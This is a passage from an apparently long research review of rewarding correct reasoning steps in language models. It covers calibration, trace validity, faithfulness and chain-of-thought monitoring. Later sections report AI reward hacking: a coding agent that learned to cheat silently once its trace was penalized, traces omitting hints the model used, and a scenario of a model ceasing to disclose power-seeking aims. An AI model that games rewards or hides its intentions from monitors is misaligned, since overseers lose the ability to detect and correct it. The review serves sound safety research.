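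An allowance like this discourages blanket hedging, but it treats a justified "perhaps" the same as an evasive one. It would also suit reasoning less well than captions, because a trace on an unfamiliar problem should express more doubt than an equally long trace on an easy one. Scoring stated probabilities works better. If a claim is 99% likely to be true, the average penalty is 0.25 for reporting 50% and only 0.01 for reporting 99%.

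A developer could get a similar effect with verbal hedges by giving hedged claims smaller rewards and penalties. Suppose a flat claim earns 1 point if true and loses 3 if false, while a hedged claim earns 0.4 if true and loses 0.1 if false. The model then scores best by omitting claims it considers less than 20% likely, hedging those between 20% and about 83%, and stating the rest flatly. Hedging the 30% hypothesis earns 0.05 points on average, whereas stating it flatly loses 1.8. This scoring gives "perhaps" a definite meaning and rewards the model for using it accurately, but obvious truths still earn the most, so padding remains a problem.

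### Whether scorers mark down hedges

All of this assumes the scorer follows the rule. A learned scorer may instead give higher scores to confident language, in which case training will remove hedges even if the developer didn't intend it.

Models that score whole answers often rate direct answers above hedged ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, which developers use to train language models towards answers people prefer. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some otherwise unchanged answers. When the correct answer carried this hedge, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, though a developer would want the reverse. The researchers found the direction in each model's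 internal activity that separated hedged from direct answers, and reduced the bias by removing that direction.

When used as judges, general-purpose language models show a similar bias. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), they graded answers to job interview questions and gave hedged answers an average score of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. But an interviewer may reasonably value confidence for its own sake, so this is weaker evidence about how a judge would treat a step in a proof.

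Shihab and colleagues ran the closest test on scorers of individual steps. They added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition" to the steps of 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows how often this and two other changes raised a solution's score by more than 10%, although none of them made the solution more correct.

| Scorer | Certainty words added | Steps reordered | Redundant steps added |
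|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 6.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 13.9% | 21.5% | 47.6% |
| RLHFlow | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Skywork | 9.5% | 30.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 8.1% | 15.1% | 38.8% |

Certainty words had a fairly small effect on most of the scorers. They weakened the link between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness about as little as neutral filler did. This suggests that step scorers are less sensitive to tone than the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. However, Shihab and colleagues only made flat claims sound more certain, never less. Unlike "clearly", "perhaps" changes what a step asserts, so a scorer could give "Clearly, 12 is divisible by 4" the same score as the plain version and still give "Perhaps 12 is divisible by 4" a lower one, particularly if its training data contained few tentative steps.

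### What doubt does inside a trace

Deleting doubts and dead ends from a trace can make the model too confident in its answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their calibration also improved steadily through the trace, which did not happen with the ordinary models.

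To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning traces of one 32-billion-parameter model, then asked that model for its answer and confidence again. One edit removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Another removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the reasoning that supported the final answer. The table shows the results on two sets of factual questions. The last column is the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

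| Trace | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA | Right ranked above wrong, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.195 | 78% |
| Hedges removed | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.262 | 84% |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.341 | 73% |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.359 | 69% |

When Yoon and colleagues removed hedges or alternatives from finished reasoning traces on TriviaQA, accuracy hardly changed, but calibration error more than doubled without hedges and nearly quadrupled without alternatives. Removing hedges made the model overconfident, though its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Removing alternatives worsened both calibration and this separation. A penalty that keeps unsuccessful hypotheses out of the trace could have a similar effect, because the model would judge its confidence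 from a trace containing only the case for its answer. However, a model trained under a penalty might learn to express uncertainty in some other way, which editing finished traces doesn't allow.

Longer reasoning does not always improve calibration. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and found that larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Yoon and colleagues also found that forcing a model to continue with "Wait" did not reliably improve its calibration. Their result supports keeping useful alternatives in the trace rather than simply adding text. A lack of alternatives may also explain why training on correctness made calibration worse on new tasks in Damani and colleagues' experiment, since the traces from that training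 averaged only 92 tokens on the main task and left little room to consider them.

In mathematics, suppressing expressions of uncertainty can also reduce accuracy. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that five models did worse on the 2024 AIME after each was fine-tuned on 800 of its own traces. These traces all reached the right answer, but the models had written them with such expressions suppressed. The strongest model fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and another from 16.7% to 3.3%. The models also became less likely to correct themselves.

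This is the most direct evidence here that removing expressed uncertainty from a model's reasoning does harm. The comparison is with the original models, so some of the drop may come from the fine-tuning itself, and suppressing phrases like "maybe" probably suppressed some of the checks that follow them. But a step penalty could also remove both the phrases and the checks. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports a related problem in models that learn from a copy of themselves that can see the solution. Training on correct reasoning can still make a model worse if it suppresses too much expressed uncertainty.

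Training doesn't always make traces sound more certain, though. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) tracked words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" during two kinds of self-distillation. These words became much more common under one method and stayed about level under the other. Answers did not improve with the increase, and under both methods wrong responses contained more of these words than correct ones. More doubt in a trace may therefore mean that the model is checking its work carefully or that it is stuck.

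The evidence on final answers more consistently shows that models express too little doubt. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), models often refuse far less after training that rewards correct answers, and they remain confident when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75% of wrong answers. Hedges still carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. Researchers could make the same comparison for reasoning steps by checking how often claims that follow "perhaps" are false, before and after training with a penalty. If the penalty works as intended, unhedged claims should become more reliable while the model keeps writing down ideas it is unsure about.

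## Whether step rewards make traces valid and faithful

An outcome reward reinforces a right answer whether or not the reasoning supports it. In one example from 2022, a model was asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12. A step reward ought to remove false sentences like that one. It is less clear that removing them would make the trace a better record of how the model reached its answer.

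### False working behind right answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and had people check 200 correct solutions from each version. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one either by taking the most common answer or by using a trained scorer.

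| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on steps | Scorer trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |
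| Imitation, then reinforcement from a scorer trained on answers | Scorer trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two rows are the classic argument for process feedback. The models got almost the same number of answers wrong, but the one that had imitated human-written steps made far fewer errors in the steps leading to its correct answers. The labels are noisy, though, and the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to agree on an error, or 31.7% if one was enough.

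The later rows are less favourable to step rewards. Reinforcement on steps did not reduce false steps below the 3.5% that imitation and a good scorer had already reached. It also never penalized a false step directly, since the model learned to imitate the best-scoring of 96 candidates at each point. A scorer trained only on final answers did just as well, and its verdicts matched human step labels more often (85%) than its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They expect this to hold less well outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can lead to a good result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

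### Whether outcome rewards improve reasoning by themselves

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers also improves the reasoning behind them. They were responding to evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but that the base model often catches up when given hundreds of attempts. Some researchers concluded that training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes were lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with 1,024 attempts can easily reach the right one through faulty reasoning.

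They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the trace were right, and called this measure CoT-Pass@K, where K is the number of attempts. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each trace several times. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its untrained version through 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The difference was smaller on easier problems, and there was none on a set with many physics questions.

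Their explanation is simple enough to work through. Let v be the share of rollouts with a valid trace, α the chance that a valid trace ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an invalid one does. If training subtracts the group's mean without rescaling, the average advantages are:

valid trace: (1 − v)(α − β)

invalid trace: −v(α − β)

As long as α is greater than β, training makes valid traces more common, even though the grader checks only the final answer. Suppose half the traces are valid, and valid traces end in the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) while invalid ones do so 30% of the time (β = 0.3). The mean reward is 0.6, and the average advantage is +0.3 for valid traces and −0.3 for invalid ones. But an invalid trace that ends in the right answer gets an advantage of +0.4, the same as a valid trace with the right answer. Outcome reward discourages invalid traces only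 through the wrong answers they produce. If both kinds almost always end in the right answer, α − β is close to zero and training barely favors valid traces.

This happened in Wen and colleagues' own training run. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly nearly every time. For the median such question, the judge accepted only about 70% of the traces that led to right answers. More training on answers could not fix the rejected traces, because every rollout in the group earned the same reward. A step reward could, because it favors valid traces over invalid ones even when all the answers are right. This is a strong argument for a step penalty, although the 70% depends on a small judge that may have rejected some sound traces.

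Outcome reward also reinforces lucky guesses on questions that are too hard for the model. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, sampled 32 solutions to each question. When only a few were right, often none of them had sound reasoning, which makes sense because a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Yet each right answer gets a larger update when fewer solutions are right. With DeepSeek's rescaling, a single right answer among 32 has an advantage of +5.6, while each of 24 right answers has only +0.58.

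Their remedy uses the 32 results to estimate the probability that the model does better than guessing, and gives less credit to right answers where that probability is low. With five answer options, the probability is below 1% after one success in 32 and almost 100% after 16. The adjustment needs no step labels, and it increased both accuracy and the share of right answers with valid working.

### Whether the model uses what it writes

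Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, reach a less encouraging conclusion about outcome rewards, but they measured different properties. Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token and made the model answer immediately. They then compared p_k, the probability of its eventual answer after k tokens, with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens:

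causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The trace's causal importance is close to 0 if the model would answer 33 to the counting problem before writing any reasoning, and much higher if 33 becomes likely only after the model identifies the overlap in step 4.

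Sufficiency measures whether the trace alone leads to a clear answer. The researchers deleted the stated answer and asked another model to follow the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. The trace scored 1 if both attempts gave the same answer and 0 otherwise. "25 multiples of 4, plus 16 multiples of 6, minus 8 counted twice" should pass, but "apply the usual counting rule" should not. Neither score measures truth, so a trace that forgets to subtract the 8 and answers 41 could do well on both.

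Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it only for right answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On 18, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had effectively chosen its answer before it started to reason. To check this, they trained the model again to answer without a trace. It did about 5 points better without one on puzzles where both scores had ended below 0.15, but about 18 points worse where either score was high.

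By the end of training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, one Llama model's trace read "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from its instructions. A penalty on false steps would not apply to this trace, because it contains no claims.

The two groups' results conflict less than they appear to. Wen and colleagues tested whether the steps were correct, mostly on competition mathematics, while Yu and colleagues tested whether the model used its steps, mostly on puzzles it could often solve without writing anything down. When Yu and colleagues instead trained the model on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Among the 40 puzzles, causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Outcome reward seems to improve the trace when the model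 needs the trace to find the answer.

Yu and colleagues also tried adding either the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the outcome reward. Either addition generally raised both scores, and accuracy matched that of outcome-only training. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its trace, so they also used a stricter score that ignores such repetition, and this rose too. On eight puzzles where both scores had been close to zero, imitating just 64 worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65.

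So developers can train a model to rely more on its trace without making it less accurate. But these rewards didn't depend on whether the steps were true, so their success doesn't show that penalizing false steps would have the same effect.

### What happened when training rewarded correct steps

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared step and outcome rewards on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The step reward was the share of steps whose results matched a calculation in the reference solution to a GSM8K problem, with a deduction for traces much longer than the reference. The researchers measured accuracy on the full test set and validity on 45 questions.

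| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Average difference from the reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |

The model trained only with step rewards was the most accurate but had the fewest valid traces. The abstract says its steps were more valid than those from outcome training, but the detailed results show the opposite. Its traces were long, sometimes repeated steps, and frequently contained inconsistencies or contradictions. Adding a small outcome reward nearly tripled the share of valid traces and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

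These figures come from single training runs, and 22% of 45 questions is only 10 traces. The untrained model's accuracy isn't comparable with the rest, because it answered without showing its working. Even so, the result fits earlier evidence that models find ways to collect step rewards unless something else constrains them, and a trace can contain many correct calculations without forming a coherent argument.

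Other experiments found clearer benefits. *GRACE* (2026) scored each step by whether the documents supplied with a question supported it. With a reward for task performance alone, a 1.7-billion-parameter model got better at the task, but its average step score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a step reward improved both measures, and models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also did better with the step reward than without it. The final scores came from separate judge models, so the gain was probably not just a matter of learning to please the scorer used in training. (*GRACE* calls this property faithfulness, but it means faithfulness to the documents, which says nothing about the model's own computation.)

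*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that checking the steps raised accuracy by 4–5% on problems longer than those in training and encouraged more faithful reasoning. One version rewarded a right answer only if the process passed the check, much like the all-steps rule that gives no reward to a trace that corrects itself. This version also worked well, so a strict rule can succeed where the check is reliable.

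On logical deduction and linear algebra, however, *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) found no process reward that gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes. The researchers divided traces into steps in several ways and scored the steps with a language model judge, with rules that matched intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. Even when a reward looked plausible, it suited only one kind of task.

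### Useful traces that fail the check

In the iGSM experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, the model trained on valid traces produced them consistently only on problems of familiar length. Its training problems had up to 15 operations, and at 15 only 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. This rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and to the 31.6% mentioned earlier at 23. Doubling the amount of training made little difference.

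One of their examples shows how a wrong step can still give the right number. A problem asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh with 21 manatees, each of which has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). To find the organs in one manatee, the model should add the number of glands to the number of ilea. If it adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea instead, it still calculates 21 + 18 and gets the right result, but the step makes no sense.

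On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces, and in 377 of these the only fault was a step that used the wrong quantities. The answer was still correct in 234 of the 377 because the wrong quantity or the result happened to have the right value, and in another 119 because a later step multiplied the error by zero. Such coincidences are common in iGSM because all arithmetic is modulo 23, which leaves only 23 possible values. They should be rarer in ordinary problems. A scorer that only checked the arithmetic would have missed all 377 errors.

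The researchers then shuffled the tokens in the first 10% of each training trace's sentences into a single unreadable block, leaving the rest intact. The models learned to write the same kind of gibberish, so none of their traces passed the check. The table shows how often the models answered correctly. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
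|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Shuffling 10% of the sentences made almost no difference to accuracy, and even the model with 30% shuffled did far better than one with no trace. The shuffled block still contained the right names and numbers, so the model could perhaps use them although a reader could not. Validity still mattered, because accuracy fell as more sentences were shuffled, and traces from other problems were useless on long problems. But rewarding accuracy alone puts little pressure on a model to keep every sentence readable and true, so a developer who wants that has to train for it.

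These models learned by imitation and were never penalized for their own mistakes. A step penalty might generalize better to longer problems because it would act on the errors the model itself makes. It would still need a scorer that can check whether a step used the right quantities.

### Why a valid trace can be unfaithful

Even a trace with no false steps can misrepresent how the model found its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which nine open models settled on an answer. They used the logit lens to convert each model's internal activity at the end of each step into probabilities for the next token. They treated the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the trace by then.

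The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches that the researchers classified, the internal signal had already settled while the model went on writing what looked like reasoning. The results depended heavily on the task. Agreement reached 91% for one model on a set of logic problems, but was only 4% for another on a planning task.

Much of the extra text seems to have been unnecessary for reaching the answer. When Li and colleagues replaced it with other text, accuracy stayed the same. Cutting a trace off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step, which suggests the model no longer needed that part of the reasoning. The method follows only the correct answer and can miss a commitment that the model represents across several tokens, so the 61.9% figure is rough. But the replacement and truncation experiments support the main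 finding.

Li and colleagues warn that process reward models may reward reasoning written to support an answer the model has already chosen. Suppose a model settles on 33 as soon as it reads the counting problem, then writes five true steps that lead to 33. The trace is valid, so any accurate step scorer gives it full marks. Training then makes traces like this more likely, even though the model didn't use the steps to find the answer.

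An omission can also make a true trace misleading. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which Puduppully and colleagues cite, tested whether models mention using hints planted in the question, and found that a trace can omit something that influenced the answer. If a model takes 33 from a hint and then writes a sound derivation, no individual step is false. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning can raise a model's reward while the model mostly doesn't mention its shortcuts. It also reports that changing the structure of training made models more likely to mention them.

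A penalty can also make a faithful trace less faithful. Suppose the model really does reach 41 before it corrects for the overlap. A penalty might teach it to allow for the overlap from the start, and its new trace would be both valid and faithful. Or the model might keep calculating 41 internally and write only the corrected sum, which would make the trace more valid but less faithful. The text could be identical in both cases, so a scorer given only the text would reward them equally.

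To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity, for example by looking for a hidden 41. Yu et al. and Li et al. have tools that could help, but neither group used them before and after penalizing false steps.

The second outcome is probably more likely on easy problems, where the model can do the work without writing it down. In the iGSM experiments, models trained on traces from other problems still solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only about 20% of those with 15. A model may be unable to solve a long problem without writing down its intermediate results, which makes it somewhat more likely to keep real work in the trace, although the shuffled traces show that a person may not be able to read it.

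### What a penalty on false steps can reach

The cases above fall on both sides of the line. The table assumes a scorer that never mislabels a step.

| Trace | Does a penalty on false steps discourage it? |
|---|---|
| "There are 2 days in a day", in a solution with the right answer | Yes |
| A step that uses the wrong quantity but gets the right number | Only if the scorer checks where the number came from |
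| "Reasoning process here" | No, because it claims nothing |
| A true derivation written after the model has settled on its answer | No |
| A true derivation that leaves out a hint the model used | No |
| "So 41", when the model really did add 25 and 16 | Yes, although the step is faithful |

A developer can therefore reasonably expect a good penalty to reduce false statements, particularly on problems the model already answers correctly every time, where outcome reward provides no further training signal. This helps readers who use the working to learn a method or check a proof. It helps much less if they want to know why the model gave its answer, and could leave them worse off if the working looks more convincing without being a more accurate record of how the model reached that answer.

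Adding a reward for causal importance would address part of this gap, because a derivation written after the model has settled on an answer scores close to zero. But a model could game this reward by keeping the probability of its answer low until the end of the trace, even if it could have answered much earlier. The reward would also give a high score to a false step that the model relied on, so the two rewards would sometimes conflict on a step like "so 41".

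## Effects on the ability to monitor a model

Developers monitor a model's traces partly to catch things that its answers and actions don't reveal. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists mistakes as well as unauthorised actions among the things monitoring should detect. Developers typically have one frontier model review another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

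While training one of its early reasoning models, OpenAI had GPT-4o, a less capable model, monitor it for reward hacking in coding tasks. *CoT Monitoring*, the paper about the experiment, reports that GPT-4o did much better when it could read the reasoning trace than when it saw only actions and outputs. Korbak and colleagues think this kind of monitoring is promising but may be fragile, and they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Penalizing false steps is one such decision, because it changes the text that monitors read.

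### Making fewer errors or writing fewer down

A model can escape a penalty on "so 41" by making the error without writing it down. The main thing that discourages this is its own need for the trace. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a written false step costs c. A model that writes "so 41" goes on to reach the right answer with probability q. A model that makes the same error silently reaches it with probability s, which is usually lower because there is nothing on the page to recheck. Then:

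expected reward if the model writes the error = q − c

expected reward if the model keeps it silent = s

Let q be the model's expected reward, before any penalty, when it writes an error down, s its expected reward when it works silently, and c the penalty for the written error. The model does better by staying silent when c is greater than q − s. If q is 0.75 and s is 0.40, it does better by writing the error down as long as the penalty is below 0.35. If the model gets better at working in its head and s rises to 0.70, that limit falls to 0.05. Once s equals q, any penalty favours silence. Avoiding the error would be better than either, but the model can't always do that on a hard problem.

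### Penalizing talk of cheating

OpenAI has published arguments on both sides of this question. In 2023 it claimed that process supervision is good for safety. The research behind that claim used step scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so it couldn't show whether a model trained on such scores would learn to hide anything.

In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a coding agent on tasks where it could cheat, and lowered its reward whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning trace. The agent cheated less and solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of it because the trace no longer showed signs of cheating.

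The monitor in this experiment saw only the trace. One that also saw the agent's code might have caught more, so the result shows the effect on the trace, not on oversight as a whole. Baker and colleagues advise developers of frontier models not to put strong pressure on traces. They accept that light pressure can make a model more capable and better behaved, but warn that developers would struggle to tell when the model had started to hide its intentions.

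### Whether honest mistakes are different

Baker and colleagues penalized talk of cheating, whereas a penalty on "so 41" would target a mistake. The biggest difference is which behavior the rest of the reward encourages. The table uses invented figures. A right answer or a successful cheat gets a reward of 1, an honest attempt at the coding task succeeds 30% of the time, and the penalty is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Reward for the result | Penalty | Total |
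|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and says so | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats silently | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Works honestly | 0.3 on average | 0 | 0.3 |
| Writes "so 41" and answers 41 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gets 41 silently and answers 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes "so 41", corrects it and answers 33 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gets 41 silently, corrects it silently and answers 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never gets 41 and answers 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

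The coding agent gets the most reward by cheating silently, so training pushes it to do that. A mistake that the model never corrects gets no reward even if it stays hidden, and the model does best by not making it. The result about cheating is therefore a poor guide to uncorrected mistakes. Corrected mistakes, which are what a penalty on step 3 concerns, are more worrying because the model gets as much reward for hiding a mistake and its repair as for never making the mistake.

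A penalty on false claims would also preserve some evidence that is useful to a monitor. "I'll copy the answer from the test file" is true if the model goes on to do it, so a scorer that judged only truth would not penalize it. The scorer might penalize a cover story, such as a false claim to have solved the task properly, and so make the trace more useful. To do this, it would need accurate information about what the model did, which is often what the monitor is trying to find out.

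However, actions are often dangerous because the model believes something false, and a penalty on false claims could hide that belief from a monitor. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder because it wrongly believes the folder is a copy of another one. If it writes "this is a duplicate" in its reasoning, a monitor can check the claim and block the deletion. If a penalty has taught the agent to leave out claims that might be false, the monitor sees only a command to delete a folder. This can happen even if the model doesn't know the claim is false. Training only has to make it less likely to write the kinds of claims that often turn out to be wrong, which are the ones most worth checking.

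Mistakes and misconduct can also look the same in a model's reasoning. "These tests are out of date, so I can remove them" may be an honest error or an excuse. A truth scorer would give this claim a low score either way, and if removing the tests earns reward, the agent can keep removing them and drop the explanation, as in the second row of the table. So the finding about cheating probably applies well to false claims that justify a rewarded action, but poorly to mistakes that only lead to wrong answers.

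### Traces graded by accident

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had accidentally exposed some traces to the graders that assign rewards during training. OpenAI found its errors by running a new automatic detection system on past training. The graders were language models that scored a record of each attempt, and that record had included the trace. OpenAI gave a draft of its account to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. An earlier Redwood Research post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, discusses Anthropic's errors.

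| Model | Extent of the exposure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | The affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of training episodes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier error | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |

OpenAI concluded that its errors probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Letting the graders see the trace made no easily measured difference to their scores. The models' results on the monitorability tests from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its monitorability score unchanged, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

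OpenAI then ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces, to see how much pressure would change them. One property it examined was how confident the traces sounded. A step penalty could also favour confident text if its scorer marks down expressions of doubt. The amounts of training in these experiments did not change the traces substantially. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accidents had in any released model.

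The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused him. He was still concerned about possible small effects on rare disclosures. OpenAI had compared graders that could see the trace with graders that couldn't. But two graders that can't see it may disagree on perhaps 3% of rollouts just because their prompts differ slightly, and that much noise would hide an effect on 1% of rollouts.

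The review gives an example. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all rollouts, or 15 in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) In a training run of ten trillion tokens, the reviewer's guess at the scale, that would still come to 150 million tokens. The model could learn to stop mentioning such wishes while its general monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed disclosures of this kind at about 3%. OpenAI's staff told him they also thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

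In this scenario, a monitor would probably still notice if the model tried to do something harmful, because the model's trace would make that clear. But the developer would lose evidence about the model's aims, which is harder to replace than evidence about a single action.

A deliberate step penalty would apply far more pressure than these accidents did. It could affect every rollout instead of 1.5%, and its scorer would judge the trace directly, whereas OpenAI's graders seem to have largely ignored it. OpenAI's finding is therefore reassuring about brief, weak exposure but is little evidence about a strong penalty. A change in how often a model writes down false steps would at least be easier to detect, because they are much more common than confessions of misaligned goals.

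Less public evidence exists about the effects of Anthropic's errors. A reader's comment under Redwood's post quotes a statement that the 8% came from three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. One of the post's authors suspects that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think the errors are the main cause. He thinks the difference arises because Claude sometimes reasons in its visible output, and training on that output also affects the trace, since the model doesn't distinguish strongly between the two.

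Because of this spillover, leaving the trace out of the reward may not be enough to protect it. Models can also inherit habits from earlier models whose outputs they learn from. Redwood Research thinks both effects are plausibly more important than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading, and warns against focusing too much on keeping traces away from graders.

Developers can check for such errors with fairly little effort. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward system receives. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, the sample will include at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. If an error affects only 0.01% of episodes, the sample would catch it about 1% of the time. For rarer errors, the post proposes changing only the trace to see whether the reward changes. The same test would show whether a step scorer rewards particular edits to a trace,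 including edits that only remove an admission of error.

### What developers say they grade

OpenAI said in April 2026 that it aims to avoid "applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought". It also promised to publish monitorability results for new reasoning models as long as monitoring traces remains important to its safety strategy. It explained that monitors need traces to stay informative and legible. The wording doesn't distinguish between rewarding correct steps and rewarding good conduct, so taken literally, it rules out any strong step penalty but allows a weak one.

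Anthropic's position was less settled. According to Redwood Research, the traces of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, reached the oversight process because the company was unclear about whether avoiding this was a priority. Anthropic described the later exposures as technical errors, which suggests that it had by then decided to keep traces out of the reward. Redwood adds that protecting traces was not a top priority because Anthropic's risk report doesn't depend much on monitoring them. Redwood's account gives no sign that Anthropic treats factual errors separately either.

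A stated policy may also differ from what happens in training. In the same post, Redwood congratulated OpenAI for apparently keeping its reasoning traces out of the reward, before OpenAI made its own disclosure.

### Monitorability without a step penalty

To know what a step penalty does to monitorability, a researcher has to know how it changes without one. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models with rewards for the right answer and the right format only. They then planted hints in questions and had another model read the traces to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their main measure multiplies two rates:

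monitorability = (share of influenced answers that the monitor flags) × (share of uninfluenced answers that it clears)

A monitor that flags 80% of influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none.

The table shows how the score changed with different training problems, averaged over the two models. The middle column gives the largest gain over the original model in the first 300 training steps, which makes that period look slightly better than it was. The last column gives the further change from that peak.

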